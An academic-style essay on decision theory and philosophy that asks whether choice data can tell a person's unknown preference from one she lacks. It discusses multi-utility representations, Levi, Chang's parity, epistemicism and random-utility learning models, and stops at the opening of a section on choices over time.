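# Whether behavior can tell an unknown preference from a missing one

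## The two readings of an unsure choice

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a person's ranking of two options, and the usual evidence for it is what she chooses. That evidence is hard to interpret when she puts the decision off, says she cannot decide, or takes one option today and the other next week. She may have a definite preference that she does not know, or she may have no preference until she makes up her mind. Whether behavior could show which of these is true matters to anyone who wants to learn what people value from what they do.

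Suppose an experimenter shows a woman a mug and a price list. Each row pairs the mug with a whole-dollar sum, and she can answer that she is sure she prefers the mug, sure she prefers the money, or not sure. She is sure she prefers the mug up to $3 and the money from $9 upward, but she is not sure from $4 to $8. Experimental economists call this range her imprecision interval. The term applies whatever her reason for being unsure.

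Suppose the woman with the mug is unsure of her own tastes rather than of the facts about the mug. She has held it and knows how often she would use it, but still cannot say whether she would rather have it than $6. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, describe a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies, either because she is unsure how likely she is to fall ill or because she is unsure how much risk she is willing to bear. A doctor might help with the doubt about illness, but the doubt about risk, like the doubt about the mug, is about one's own tastes.

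On the ignorance reading, she has an exact switching price, the amount at which the mug and the money are worth the same to her, but she does not know it. If it is $6.20, she already prefers the mug to $5 and $7 to the mug, but is unaware of both facts. On the indeterminacy reading, no amount in the range is her switching price. If someone asks whether she prefers the mug to $6, neither "yes" nor "no" nor "they are exactly equal" is true of her yet. She may still settle, that is, form a preference that nothing in her earlier attitudes had fixed, rather than discover one she already had.

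The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two terms that closely match the two readings. Incompleteness is "uniquely resolvable" when there is an underlying complete preference that introspection, observation or inference could reveal. It is "multiply resolvable" when it could be resolved in several ways and nothing determines which. The encyclopedia also allows for incompleteness that is never resolved. The indeterminacy reading covers that case too, since it concerns only what is true of the woman now.

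### Preferences with gaps

A person has a sharp preference between two options if she prefers one or if the two are exactly equal for her. Her preferences are complete if she has a sharp preference between every two options, and incomplete if they leave some pair unranked. On the ignorance reading, the woman's preferences are complete over the whole price list, but she doesn't fully know them. On the indeterminacy reading, her preferences are incomplete.

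An unranked pair is easily confused with a tie. The woman always prefers more money to less, so if her ties carry over from pair to pair, at most one amount can tie with the mug. If $5 and $6 were both exactly as good as the mug, they would be exactly as good as each other. Her five unsure rows therefore cannot all be ties. A single choice shows much less, because if she takes the mug instead of $6, she may have preferred the mug, found the two equally good, or been undecided and chosen only because she had to. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) treats distinguishing indifference from indecision as an open problem for anyone who works from decision data.

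John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, assumed completeness but called the assumption "very dubious". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the economist Robert Aumann (1962) developed a theory without it. He looked for a single utility function *u* such that *u*(x) is greater than *u*(y) whenever the person prefers x to y. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that one such function does not fully characterize an incomplete ranking. The function assigns a number to every option, including the mug and $6, so nobody could tell from the numbers which comparisons the person really makes and which come only from the function.

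Later theorists replaced the single function with a set *U* of them. In this form, which Nielsen and Rigotti among others credit to Aumann, the rule is:

x is at least as good as y for her if and only if *u*(x) ≥ *u*(y) for every *u* in *U*.

She prefers x outright when, in addition, at least one function in *U* ranks x strictly higher. Where the functions disagree, the pair is unranked.

For the mug, the set contains one function *u*ₚ for each price *p* from $3.50 to $8.50, which values the mug at *p* and every sum of money at its face value. (The list goes up in whole dollars, so the exact endpoints are a guess.) All of these functions rank the mug above $3 and $9 above the mug. They differ on every row from $4 to $8. At $4, for example, the function with *p* = 3.50 ranks the money higher, while nearly all the others rank the mug higher. The set therefore reproduces her answers exactly.

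The rule allows two readings of the set *U*. On the first, one member is the woman's true utility function, and the comparisons on which all the members agree are the ones she can be sure of without knowing which member that is. On the second, no member is truer than another, and the comparisons on which they agree are her whole preference. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) leans toward the second reading, treating an incomplete preference as what several complete preferences agree on. One of its examples is a car buyer who has to weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. But the same set of functions could also describe a buyer who has a fixed rate of exchange between safety and style and doesn't know what it is.

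Her ranking of the options also does not determine a unique set of functions. Consider only the functions with *p* = 3.50 and *p* = 8.50. Every other *u*ₚ is a weighted average of these two, so whenever they agree on a pair of options, all the rest agree as well. The two functions therefore give the same ranking as the whole continuum. McCarthy and colleagues prove the general version, that two sets of expected-utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when scaling, adding, shifting by constants and taking limits produce the same collection from both. On the ignorance reading, the difference between two functions and a continuum would be substantial, since "my price is either $3.50 or $8.50" is a much stronger claim than "my price is somewhere between them", but her ranking is the same in both cases.

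### Levi on imprecision and indeterminacy

The philosopher Isaac Levi had found the same ambiguity in sets of probabilities. Strict Bayesians, as he calls them, hold that a rational person is committed to one exact probability for every proposition that bears on her decision. They can still use a set of probability functions to list the possibilities when the person cannot tell which function is hers. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this the "black box" reading, after a metaphor of the statistician I. J. Good, and calls the probabilities imprecise. On his own reading, the person regards every function in the set as permissible to use, and the set itself is her state of belief. He calls these probabilities indeterminate. He argues that a person can refuse to name a number because she has reached "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence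 supports no single one, rather than because she knows herself poorly.

Levi's vocabulary can mislead here. His "imprecision" is the ignorance reading, whereas an imprecision interval on a price list is neutral between the two.

He illustrates the difference with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg had made famous. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

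| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose a person prefers bet I to bet II and, in a separate choice, bet IV to bet III. If *b* is her probability for black, preferring I to II requires *b* to be less than 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3 and bet III with probability 1 − *b*, so preferring IV requires *b* to be greater than 1/3. No single probability fits both preferences. But if every *b* from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, each of the four bets is the better one in its pair for some permissible value, and Levi sees nothing irrational in choosing I and then IV. A strict Bayesian who does not know her own *b* should estimate it and use the same estimate for both choices, so she cannot prefer both I and IV.

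The same rule also permits II and III, so it does not explain why people prefer I and IV. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* objects that indeterminate belief alone does not account for a person's definite preference for each of the Ellsberg options. Levi needs a further rule for choosing among permissible options. One rule he mentions, favoring the option with the best worst case, does select I and IV.

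A later example, in Levi (1999), *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, does not depend on any such rule. One gamble pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second reverses these payoffs, and a third option is to do nothing. Doing nothing beats the first gamble only if the hypothesis's probability is below 0.45, and beats the second only if it is above 0.55. Someone who declines each gamble when it is offered alone therefore cannot be following one probability throughout, though she may be following a permissible one each time. When all three options are available at once, both kinds of chooser should take a gamble, because at any probability at least one gamble is better than doing nothing.

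Levi extended the scheme from beliefs to values. He lets a person have several permissible utility functions, and says that she categorically prefers one option to another when every permissible function ranks the first higher. This is the same rule as for *U*. To apply his contrast to the mug, suppose the woman takes $5 rather than the mug on Monday, then takes the mug rather than $7 on Tuesday. No single switching price fits both choices, because the first requires a price of at most $5 and the second a price of at least $7. If her preferences are indeterminate, each choice is permissible on the day she makes it, but if she has a price she doesn't know, she should have settled on one estimate and kept to it.

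The word "ought" matters here because Levi was writing about what reason allows. A real woman who does not know her price may well guess $4.50 on Monday and $7.50 on Tuesday, and her choices would then be the same as those of a woman who has no price. In a footnote, Levi also mentions the position that one should proceed as if there were a single hidden function, without asserting that there is one. He sets it aside because it has the same consequences for decision making as the black box view. That was reasonable for his purpose, but the position is an awkward case for the question of what behavior can show, because it recommends the same choices without asserting the hidden fact.

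Ignorance and indeterminacy can also occur together. Levi insists that a person may not know her own state of belief even when that state is indeterminate, and the same could be true of tastes. Perhaps the woman's preferences have a gap only from $5 to $7, and she does not know where it ends. She would then have sharp preferences at $4 and $8 that she does not know, and no sharp preference at $6, but her answers on the price list would be the same.

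### Varying choices and plain noise

Many people make different choices when offered the same options more than once. Economists call this stochastic choice, and Agranov and Ortoleva describe it as a consistent finding that appears even when people get no feedback and so have nothing to gain from experimenting. A common way to represent it is the random utility model, in which each choice maximizes a utility function newly drawn from a fixed distribution. The set *U* can also be used here. If a new value of *p* is drawn on each occasion, with all values from $3.50 to $8.50 equally likely, the woman will take the mug over $5 on 70 percent of occasions and over $7 on 30 percent.

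These percentages don't show what the draws are. Each draw could be a guess at a fixed price, or the woman could be settling on a price where none existed. Her tastes could also change between draws, so that she has a sharp preference each time and knows it.

The woman may also have a switching price of $6, know it, and sometimes choose against it because she misreads a row or loses attention. Such errors are most likely near $6, where the stakes are smallest, so her choices would vary most in the same region where a person with an unknown price, or with none, would waver. Her report of doubt counts only somewhat against this explanation, since she loses nothing by saying "not sure" and may think the experimenter hopes to hear it. A test that compares only the ignorance and indeterminacy readings may therefore attribute to one of them variation that comes from noise around a known preference.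 Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice*, add further sources of variation, including ties and the wish to try something new, and offer methods for telling when a pattern of choice can be attributed to each.

### What "distinguish" can mean

In the weakest sense, behavior can distinguish the two readings if they assign different probabilities to some possible observation. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent for a given kind of observation if they assign the same probabilities to every possible observation of that kind. Suppose one woman has a price she doesn't know and guesses at it afresh each time, while another has no price and settles on one afresh each time. If the guesses and the settled prices follow the same distribution, the two women are equivalent as far as their choices go, though they might still differ in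 how long they take or in what they say afterward.

Identification is a stronger demand. It means recovering a feature of a model uniquely from data, given stated assumptions. If we assume that a person with an unknown price forms one estimate, keeps to it, and makes no slips, then choosing $5 over the mug on Monday and the mug over $7 on Tuesday rules out the ignorance reading. The inference is valid, but its conclusion is only as credible as the assumption that estimates are steady, and the two choices give no evidence for that assumption.

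One can also ask which reading the evidence favors. Suppose a pattern of answers is three times as probable if the woman has no preference as it is if she has an unknown one. Seeing it triples the odds that she has none, so even odds become three to one, but she may still have an unknown preference. Getting the figure of three times requires one model of how people choose when they do not know their preference and another of how they choose when they have none, because neither reading by itself implies how often an unsure person takes the mug. The following sections use "distinguish" in all three senses. A proof that choices alone cannot identify the right reading would still leave room for other evidence to favor one.

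## What would make an unknown preference exist

If the woman's switching price is $6.20 and she doesn't know it, something about her must make $6.20 the right number. Economists and philosophers disagree about what that could be because they disagree about what a preference is. On some views, an unknown price is easy to find. On others, she could have a price that none of her choices would reveal. On still others, a price that nothing could reveal does not exist.

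### Preferences as dispositions to choose

Behaviorists in economics hold that to prefer one outcome to another is, roughly, to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available (Thoma 2021, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*). Suppose nobody has ever offered the woman a choice between the mug and $6.50. On this view, if she would take the money, she prefers it, though she may not know this, just as people often don't know how they would act in a fire. Her unknown preference is an untested disposition, and making the offer is the way to discover it.

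Thoma, who has no general suspicion of talk about minds, defends this view because choices have many kinds of causes. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that describes only how choices relate to one another covers all of these cases, whatever the psychology behind them.

The rows on which the woman is unsure are harder for a behaviorist. Suppose she has to take either the mug or $6, and when she can't decide she takes whatever is on her right. With the mug on her right, she would take it every time. A behaviorist who looks only at this choice must say that she prefers the mug, and so must reject the indeterminacy reading merely because she had to take something. It is better to look at more of the pattern of her choices. If she switches when the experimenter swaps the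 two items, she has no steady disposition toward either, and so no sharp preference. The same is true if her choice would vary between reruns, in which she decides again from exactly the same starting state without remembering the first time.

A behaviorist thinks there is nothing more to a preference than the complete pattern of choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view in 2008. According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. The woman who guesses afresh at a fixed price and the woman who settles on a new price each time have the same distribution of choices. For Gul and Pesendorfer, these would be two descriptions of one case, and the question of which is correct would have no answer.

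Hausman (2023), in *subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. If we say that the woman would take the $6.50, we credit her now with a disposition that operates only if she believes she has that choice, and Hausman thinks such a disposition is already a mental state. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must take some account of a person's state of mind when they describe her options, but still identifies the preference itself with choosing.

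### Preferences as states of mind

Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of options by everything that matters to the person. Since a cause is distinct from its effects, a preference can exist without producing choices that reflect it. For example, the woman might have weighed the mug against money without being aware of it, and valued it at $6.20. If she finds no answer in herself on the unsure rows and tosses a coin, her choices on those rows will never reflect the $6.20, but on a mentalist view she may still have that price.

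Dietrich and List defend mentalism by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. The best theories of decision making attribute preferences and beliefs to people, and could not be true unless people had them. Researchers in any normal science provisionally accept whatever their best theories require, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. Dietrich and List count economics as a normal science, so they conclude that economists should accept that preferences are real. They add that a science can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and the standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson to exist before anyone had detected one.

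This is a good argument for preferences in general, but it does not establish a price of $6.20. Dietrich and List define a theory as committed only to what all its admissible models contain, where a model is one complete way the world could be if the theory is true. If each admissible model gives the woman one of the functions *u*ₚ from $3.50 to $8.50, the theory is committed to her having some price, but not to any particular amount. If another admissible model gives her the whole set and no single function, the theory is not committed even to her having a price. A theory without the completeness axiom allows such a model. Someone who accepts the argument for mentalism can therefore accept either reading of the woman's doubt.

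The philosopher W. V. Quine made the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy famous. Evidence underdetermines a theory when a rival theory fits the same observations but describes a different underlying reality. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact for either theory to get right. Quine thought that physics is only underdetermined, but that translation between languages is also indeterminate. Dietrich and List give an example of apparent indeterminacy from economics. A person's choices among gambles fix her utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so they can't show whether one outcome has twice the utility of another. Most economists conclude that the question has no answer. The woman's $6.20 might be real but undiscovered, as the Higgs boson once was, or there might be no fact about it, as most economists conclude about the ratio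 of utilities.

Choice data may not settle the question even when it has an answer. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when a large one is available, but takes the small apple when the medium one is the largest left. He may be following a norm of politeness, or he may have a more complicated preference that depends on what else is in the bowl. Both explanations fit his choices, but they describe different processes in his mind and could lead to different honest reports and different behavior in other situations. The same could be true of the woman who guesses at a price and the woman who settles on one.

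Dietrich and List count a mental state as a preference at least partly because it motivates action. The coin-tosser's price of $6.20 can meet this condition if it would motivate her in other circumstances, for example if she lost her coin. A price that would never affect any choice, report or feeling is much less plausibly a preference.

Mentalism also gives little reason to expect a price on every unsure row. Hausman himself treats complete preferences as an idealization, because having them would require a person to resolve a huge number of competing considerations. Thoma doubts that people have mental attitudes as fine-grained as the preferences in decision theory, which concern options described in great detail. People ordinarily cite desires for broadly described things, such as drinking some coffee. Hausman replies that economists need to describe options only as finely as their purpose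 requires. That reply works for coffee and tea, but it doesn't show that the woman has a state of mind accurate to ten cents.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a person's preferences are whichever ones the best overall interpretation of her assigns to her. Donald Davidson and David Lewis are most closely associated with this approach. In a 1974 paper that Thoma quotes, Lewis wrote that decision theory systematizes platitudes about "belief, desire, preference and choice". In a remark from the same year, quoted in the lecture slides *what are preferences*, Davidson described values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory".

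The case for the view begins with how we attribute preferences. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. His action alone does not show which, so an interpreter has to assign beliefs and preferences together, in the way that makes the most sense of everything he says and does. If this is the only standard for attributing preferences correctly, it is hard to see how a preference could escape an interpreter who made no mistakes and had all the evidence, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

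An interpretivist can still allow for unknown preferences. Suppose the woman says "not sure" from $4 to $8, but each time the experiment was rerun, she would choose the mug over $6 and $7 over the mug, wherever the experimenter put them. She would also be disappointed to get the option she didn't choose. The best interpretation is that she has a price between $6 and $7 but doesn't know it.

Now suppose that a price of $5, a price of $7 and no price at all fit her behavior equally well, and would still do so however much more of it an interpreter saw. For an interpretivist, nothing could make one of these interpretations correct and the others wrong, so she has no price to be ignorant of, and the indeterminacy reading is right. This conclusion depends on interpretivism. A mentalist can say that the evidence underdetermines the truth, and one who thinks that a preference could exist without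 any of these effects will say that the interpreter has missed it.

### Where reflection would lead

Another proposal is that the woman's unknown preference is what she would choose after ideal reflection, that is, if she knew all the relevant facts, had vividly imagined life with and without the mug, and had made no errors of reasoning. This has some appeal because it explains how she could be wrong about her own preference, and it fits what people do when they try to find out what they want.

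Whether it gives her a sharp preference depends on how many places good reflection could lead. Let *R* be the set of all good routes of reflection open to her, and let *p*(*r*) be her switching price at the end of route *r*. Then:

She prefers the mug to a sum *m* if and only if *p*(*r*) > *m* for every *r* in *R*.

She prefers the money if *p*(*r*) is below *m* on every route, and she values the two exactly equally if *p*(*r*) equals *m* on every route. Suppose her routes end at various prices from $5 to $7. On this account, she already prefers the mug to $4, and $8 to the mug, although she is unsure about both. At $6 she has no sharp preference. The rule has the same form as the rule for the set *U*, but uses routes of reflection instead of utility functions.

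Good routes could lead to different preferences, partly because the order of experiences can matter. If the woman reads a persuasive essay against clutter and then spends a week drinking from the mug, she may see the mug as one more thing to store. If she has the same experiences in the reverse order, she may find the essay joyless. More information may not help if she is torn between a love of well-made things and a wish to own very little, because she can't learn from facts about the mug how much of one is worth how much of the other.

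It is also unclear which routes are good. Someone has to decide how much weight reflection should give to consistency and how much to strong immediate reactions. We could use the woman's present standards, but she may be torn about those too, or come to think them mistaken. Using the standards she would hold after reflection makes the account circular, and it would rule out very little, since a person whom a preacher has talked into asceticism will usually approve of having listened to him. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) similarly argues that rationality may require a person to make her vague attitudes precise without determining how she should do so.

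None of this proves that good routes diverge. Nearly all of hers may end close to $6, and presumably none ends at $500. But rough agreement is not enough to give her a sharp preference on every row, because routes that end between $5.80 and $6.20 still lead to different choices at $6. Experimenters can observe where people end up after further thought, but not all the routes one person might have taken.

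Even complete agreement would not by itself show that the woman already has a preference. If some method of reflection led everyone to value the mug at $6, whatever they had cared about beforehand, the agreement would be a product of the method. The value she reaches through reflection can be a preference she already has only if it depends on her present attitudes.

### Ignorance of one's own taste

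Some preferences seem too immediate for a person not to know them. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) imagines someone comparing the taste of a sharp, full-bodied cup of coffee with that of a soothing, fragrant cup of tea. She judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. If all her judgments are correct, the coffee and the first cup of tea can't taste equally good to her, because anything better than one of two equally good drinks must also be better than the other. She therefore has no sharp preference between the two tastes.

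A defender of the ignorance reading must say that at least one of the judgments is wrong. Chang answers that the drinker knows everything relevant and has first-person authority over how the drinks taste to her. Anyone who insists that the drinker is mistaken must hold that she could not find out, even in principle, which drink tastes better to her, and Chang finds this incredible. Chang also argues that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. If Chang is right, the drinker does not have a sharp preference that she doesn't know about, which is the only part of the argument that matters here.

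Chang accepts that people can be wrong about taste. One extra grain of sugar, she allows, might make a drink sweeter without the drinker noticing, but she points out that coffee and tea plainly taste different. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of the coffee may fade while one savors the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang responds with a different example, two dresses that a person can see side by side.

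The first of these answers is weaker than it looks, because coffee and tea can differ greatly in flavor but very little in how much a person likes them, and she might miss the difference in liking. Chang uses lemon sorbet and apple pie in a later version, in *Hard Choices* (2017), and says that the eater's judgment settles the matter "give or take a margin of error". She recommends adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely better than before.

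But people may compare two pies more accurately than they compare a pie with a sorbet. Suppose that someone's liking for the sorbet is 50 on some scale, for the plain pie 48, and for the pie with cream 52. She can notice a difference of 2 between pies, but only differences of 5 or more between a pie and a sorbet. She will therefore judge the pie with cream better than the plain pie, but neither pie better or worse than the sorbet. Her judgments fit Chang's pattern, even though she likes the pie with cream most and the plain pie least. Adding more cream would not help Chang's argument, because once her liking for the pie reaches 55, she notices that she likes it more than the sorbet and the pattern disappears.

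Chang could reply that this person merely fails to detect which dessert she likes more, whereas the people in Chang's examples judge that neither option is better. She describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' writings at length and concludes, on good evidence, that neither shows more talent. If such judgments are common and careful, anyone who calls them mistaken must explain why people keep making the same mistake. One possible explanation is that failing to find a difference in liking feels much like finding that there is none.

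The dispute depends on what first-person authority is. If a person's judgment makes it true that neither drink tastes better to her, she cannot be wrong, and the ignorance reading fails for present tastes. If she is only a very good observer of her own liking, she can make small errors, and anyone who allows a margin of error seems to accept this. The argument is even weaker for the mug, because the woman will use it for years. Chang notes that a skeptic could accept her conclusion about coffee and tea and still suspect ignorance in the choice between two careers.

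### Boundaries that nobody can know

Epistemicists, in Chang's sense, hold that when two options are hard to compare, either one is better or they are exactly equal, even if nobody can tell which. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, finds Chang's case against them convincing. But epistemicists can draw on a general theory of vagueness, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this theory, vague words such as "bald" have sharp boundaries. The statement that a man is bald is always either true or false, so if he loses his hairs one at a time, the loss of one particular hair makes him bald.

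Williamson also explains why nobody can know which hair it is. The boundary depends on how people use the word, and a slight change in use would move it without anyone noticing. A person who correctly believed that the boundary was at a certain hair would therefore be right only by luck, and so would not know where it was.

If the mug's price rises from $3 to $9 one cent at a time, the statement that the woman prefers the mug is true at first and false at the end, so one particular cent makes it false. One particular cent also makes it true that she prefers the money. She may still have no single switching price, because the first change might come at $5 and the second at $7, leaving a gap with exact edges in which she has no sharp preference. An epistemicist about preferences closes the gap by also assuming that her preferences are complete. Both changes then happen at the same price, and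 every preference that seemed to be missing is instead unknown.

No behavior could refute this combined view. Suppose someone describes a woman without a sharp preference in full detail: how often she takes the mug, how long she hesitates, when she says "not sure" and where each route of reflection would lead her. The epistemicist accepts the whole description. He adds only that her preference changes at some particular cent, and that nobody could detect which. For any possible observation *O*, then:

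P(*O* | she has no sharp preference) = P(*O* | she has one that nobody can know)

The two hypotheses predict the same observations, whether of choices or of anything else, so no observation can shift the odds between them.

That protects the view from refutation, but it also means that no observation of the woman supports it. Its support comes from logic, particularly the wish to keep the rule that every statement is either true or false. When evidence cannot decide between theories, Dietrich and List advise choosing one that is "ontologically not too rich, but also not too sparse". By that standard, a theory that includes the hidden cent looks too rich, because the cent explains nothing the woman does. An epistemicist can answer that the cent was never meant to explain her behavior, and that giving up standard logic has drawbacks too.

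An economist who suspects an unknown preference usually has in mind one that affects behavior. A price of $6.20, for example, might keep the woman's guesses close to it, slow her down when the offer is near $6, and emerge when she thinks harder. It would then make some observations more probable than others, and a researcher could look for them. Finding none of these effects would be evidence against a price that works this way, but an epistemicist could accept that result and still believe in the hidden cent.

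## What choice data can identify in principle

Suppose we know exactly how often the woman with the mug takes it over each sum on the price list, and how often she takes each option from longer menus. Suppose also that she never chooses by mistake, so her choices vary only because she doubts her own taste. We still could not tell from these data whether she has a price she doesn't know. For single choices from fixed menus, a person who is learning about a fixed taste can choose each option exactly as often as one who settles on a preference anew each time, and the proof is short.

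### The equivalence for single choices

The proof compares two models. The random utility model suits a woman who has no price and settles on one whenever she has to choose. The other is a model of learning that *Stochastic Choice* (Strzalecki 2023) calls the main model in economics. In it, a person gives each possible state of the world a prior probability, receives a private signal about the true state, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the option with the highest expected utility. The state stays the same, but the signals vary and the researcher can't see them, so the person's choices look random. If the unknown state is the woman's own price for the mug, this models the ignorance reading.

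When there are finitely many options, choice frequencies fit a random utility model exactly when they fit a learner of this kind.

Strzalecki notes that a learner's choices fit a random utility model as long as her signals don't depend on the menu. Each signal leaves her with an expected utility for every option, and a list of expected utilities is itself a utility function. Each function then has the same probability for every menu, which is all that a random utility model requires.

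For the other half, we start with any random utility model and construct a learner to match it. Say the model draws the functions *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ with probabilities *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, and none of them has ties. Let the learner's true utility function be *w*, which can be anything at all. She began by thinking *w* unlikely and gave it a small prior probability *ε*. She gave each *u*ᵢ the prior probability (1 − *ε*)*P*ᵢ. If her true function were *u*ᵢ, she would be certain to receive signal *i*. Since it is *w*, she receives signal *i* with probability *P*ᵢ. After signal *i*, Bayes' rule gives:

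expected utility of x = (1 − *ε*) *u*ᵢ(x) + *ε* *w*(x).

If *ε* is small enough, the second term never changes the order of two options, so she chooses as *u*ᵢ would. She does this with probability *P*ᵢ, exactly as in the random utility model. (If the data contain one choice from each of many people, a simpler learner will do. Each person has one of the functions *u*ᵢ, and her signal tells her which.)

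Suppose the woman always takes the mug over $5, never takes it over $7, and takes it over $6 half the time. Perhaps her true price is $6.20, but she gives that price a probability of 10 percent and gives $5 and $7 45 percent each. She then gets either a high or a low impression of the mug. The impression is always high if her true price is $7, always low if it is $5, and equally likely to be either if it is $6.20. After a high impression she estimates her price at 0.9 × $7 + 0.1 × $6.20 = $6.92, and after a low one at $5.12, which fits the data. If $5.80 replaced $6.20 as her true price and in her beliefs, her estimates would be $6.88 and $5.08, and she would choose the same way at all three amounts. Yet she prefers the mug to $6 in the first case and $6 to the mug in the second. The data also fit a woman who has no price and settles on $5.12 or $6.92 with equal chances.

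Stronger assumptions would rule out some of these people. If we assume that a learner's impressions match her true preference more often than not, then she prefers whatever she chooses more often. But that already assumes she has a preference.

An unknown preference and a missing one can both lead someone to choose a compromise. Suppose a man is choosing between a city flat, a remote cottage and a suburban house, and doesn't know whether he cares more about convenience or quiet. If he cares more about convenience, the flat is worth 10 to him and the cottage 0. If he cares more about quiet, the values are reversed. The house is worth 6 either way. If he thinks the two are equally likely, the flat and the cottage each have an expected value of 5, so he takes the house as a hedge, even though it would not be his first choice if he knew his preference. But someone with no fixed preference who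 settles on giving convenience and quiet equal weight would also take the house, because a weighted average of the two utility functions is itself a utility function he could settle on.

Some data fit neither model. In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu can never make another option more popular. Strzalecki cites a tasting booth where the share of people who bought no jam rose from 70 percent with 6 varieties to 97 percent with 24. Learners can produce such patterns if they decide whether learning is worth the cost. In one of his examples, option x pays 0 in one state and 2 in the other, z pays the reverse, and y pays 1 in both. The states are equally likely, and finding out the state costs 0.75. With only x and y available, finding out would raise the expected payoff from 1 to 1.5, which isn't worth the cost, so the person takes y. With z also available, finding out raises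 the expected payoff from 1 to 2, so she finds out, and x goes from never being chosen to being chosen half the time. But a person without a preference could also think hard only when the menu makes it worthwhile, so this pattern doesn't favor an unknown preference over a missing one.

### Why bets and base rates do not help with tastes

If the unknown is a fact about the world, researchers can separate a person's beliefs from her tastes by offering bets on that fact. Someone who bets $10 on red on Monday and on black on Tuesday presumably wants the money on both days, so her belief has changed. *Random Choice and Private Information* shows how to judge the quality of people's private information from how much their choices vary. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) adds data on outcomes. An employer who seldom hires from some group may expect poor work from its members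 or may dislike them. With records of the work, an analyst can tell whether the employer's beliefs are wrong.

This method needs an event that both sides can check. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, points out that a payment can't depend on a person's taste, because nobody else can verify it. An experimenter can't pay the woman $10 on the condition that her price is above $6. He could offer her $10 for taking the mug over $6 next week, but then she could win by taking it, whatever she prefers. Even if he removed that incentive, the bet would measure only what she expects to choose, and a woman who won't settle on a preference until next week can also have expectations about what she will choose.

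Another method is to change how common each state is. In Strzalecki's example, people briefly see a letter and report whether it was a "c" or an "e". If the experimenter makes "c" rarer, a Bayesian should report it less often, even after the same glimpse. Suppose a glimpse is right 80 percent of the time. When the letters are equally common, a glimpse of "c" makes "c" 80 percent likely. When only a tenth of the letters are "c", it makes "c" only 31 percent likely, and she should answer "e". If her answers varied for reasons unrelated to what she believed about the letters, making "c" rarer would not have this effect.

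An experimenter can't set how often the woman prefers the mug, but he could tell her that nine out of ten people with tastes like hers came to prefer it to $6. If she has a price but doesn't know it, this is evidence about what it is, and she should take the mug more often. If she has no price, hearing what similar people chose could influence the one she settles on. Her choices may shift by the same amount in both cases.

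### When wavering counts as a gap

Ok and Tserenjigmid use the same kind of data but look at which options a person ever takes. Under their test for indecision, she prefers x to y outright if she always takes x when only those two are available. If she sometimes takes each, comparisons with other options show whether the two are tied, just as the price list showed that the mug can't be tied with every sum on the unsure rows. If they are not tied, the test counts her as undecided.

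A person who wavers between two options may have a real gap in her preferences, or she may not know what she prefers. Ok and Tserenjigmid include a lack of information about one's own tastes among the causes of indecision, along with the difficulty of weighing several attributes. Their incomplete ranking leaves out every comparison on which she wavers without being indifferent, whether she doesn't know her preference or has none.

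They also examine the additive random utility model, which gives each option a fixed utility and adds a new random error to it on each occasion. They prove that choices from this model always fit a person who maximizes an incomplete ranking and picks at random from the options that nothing else on the menu beats. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, the choices also fit a person with a complete ranking who experiments, choosing her favorite most often and lower-ranked options less often. This experimenter "knows what she likes best", so her preference is neither unknown nor missing.

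Suppose such a model predicts that a woman will choose a mug over a scarf 60 percent of the time. She may have no preference and pick at random, with some habit favoring the mug. She may prefer the mug, know it, and occasionally try the scarf. By the equivalence result, she may also be learning about a fixed preference, which could even be for the scarf.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A person who takes x over y 99 times out of 100 can pass their test for indifference, although it is more natural to think that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. A failed test is more informative. The man choosing a home might decide each time that only convenience matters or that only quiet does. He would sometimes take the suburban house over the flat and sometimes over the cottage, but never when all three were available. This fails the test for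 indecision, because someone who picks at random from unbeaten options would sometimes take the house from the full menu. The test therefore separates two ways of choosing without a preference, but it doesn't separate either of them from learning, since a man who gets a clear signal each time about which taste is his would also never take the house from all three.

### Following people over time

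The learner in the static model has to forget each impression before the next choice. Otherwise she would combine her impressions and gradually discover her price. This suggests looking at sequences of choices, which might reveal learning that single choices don't.

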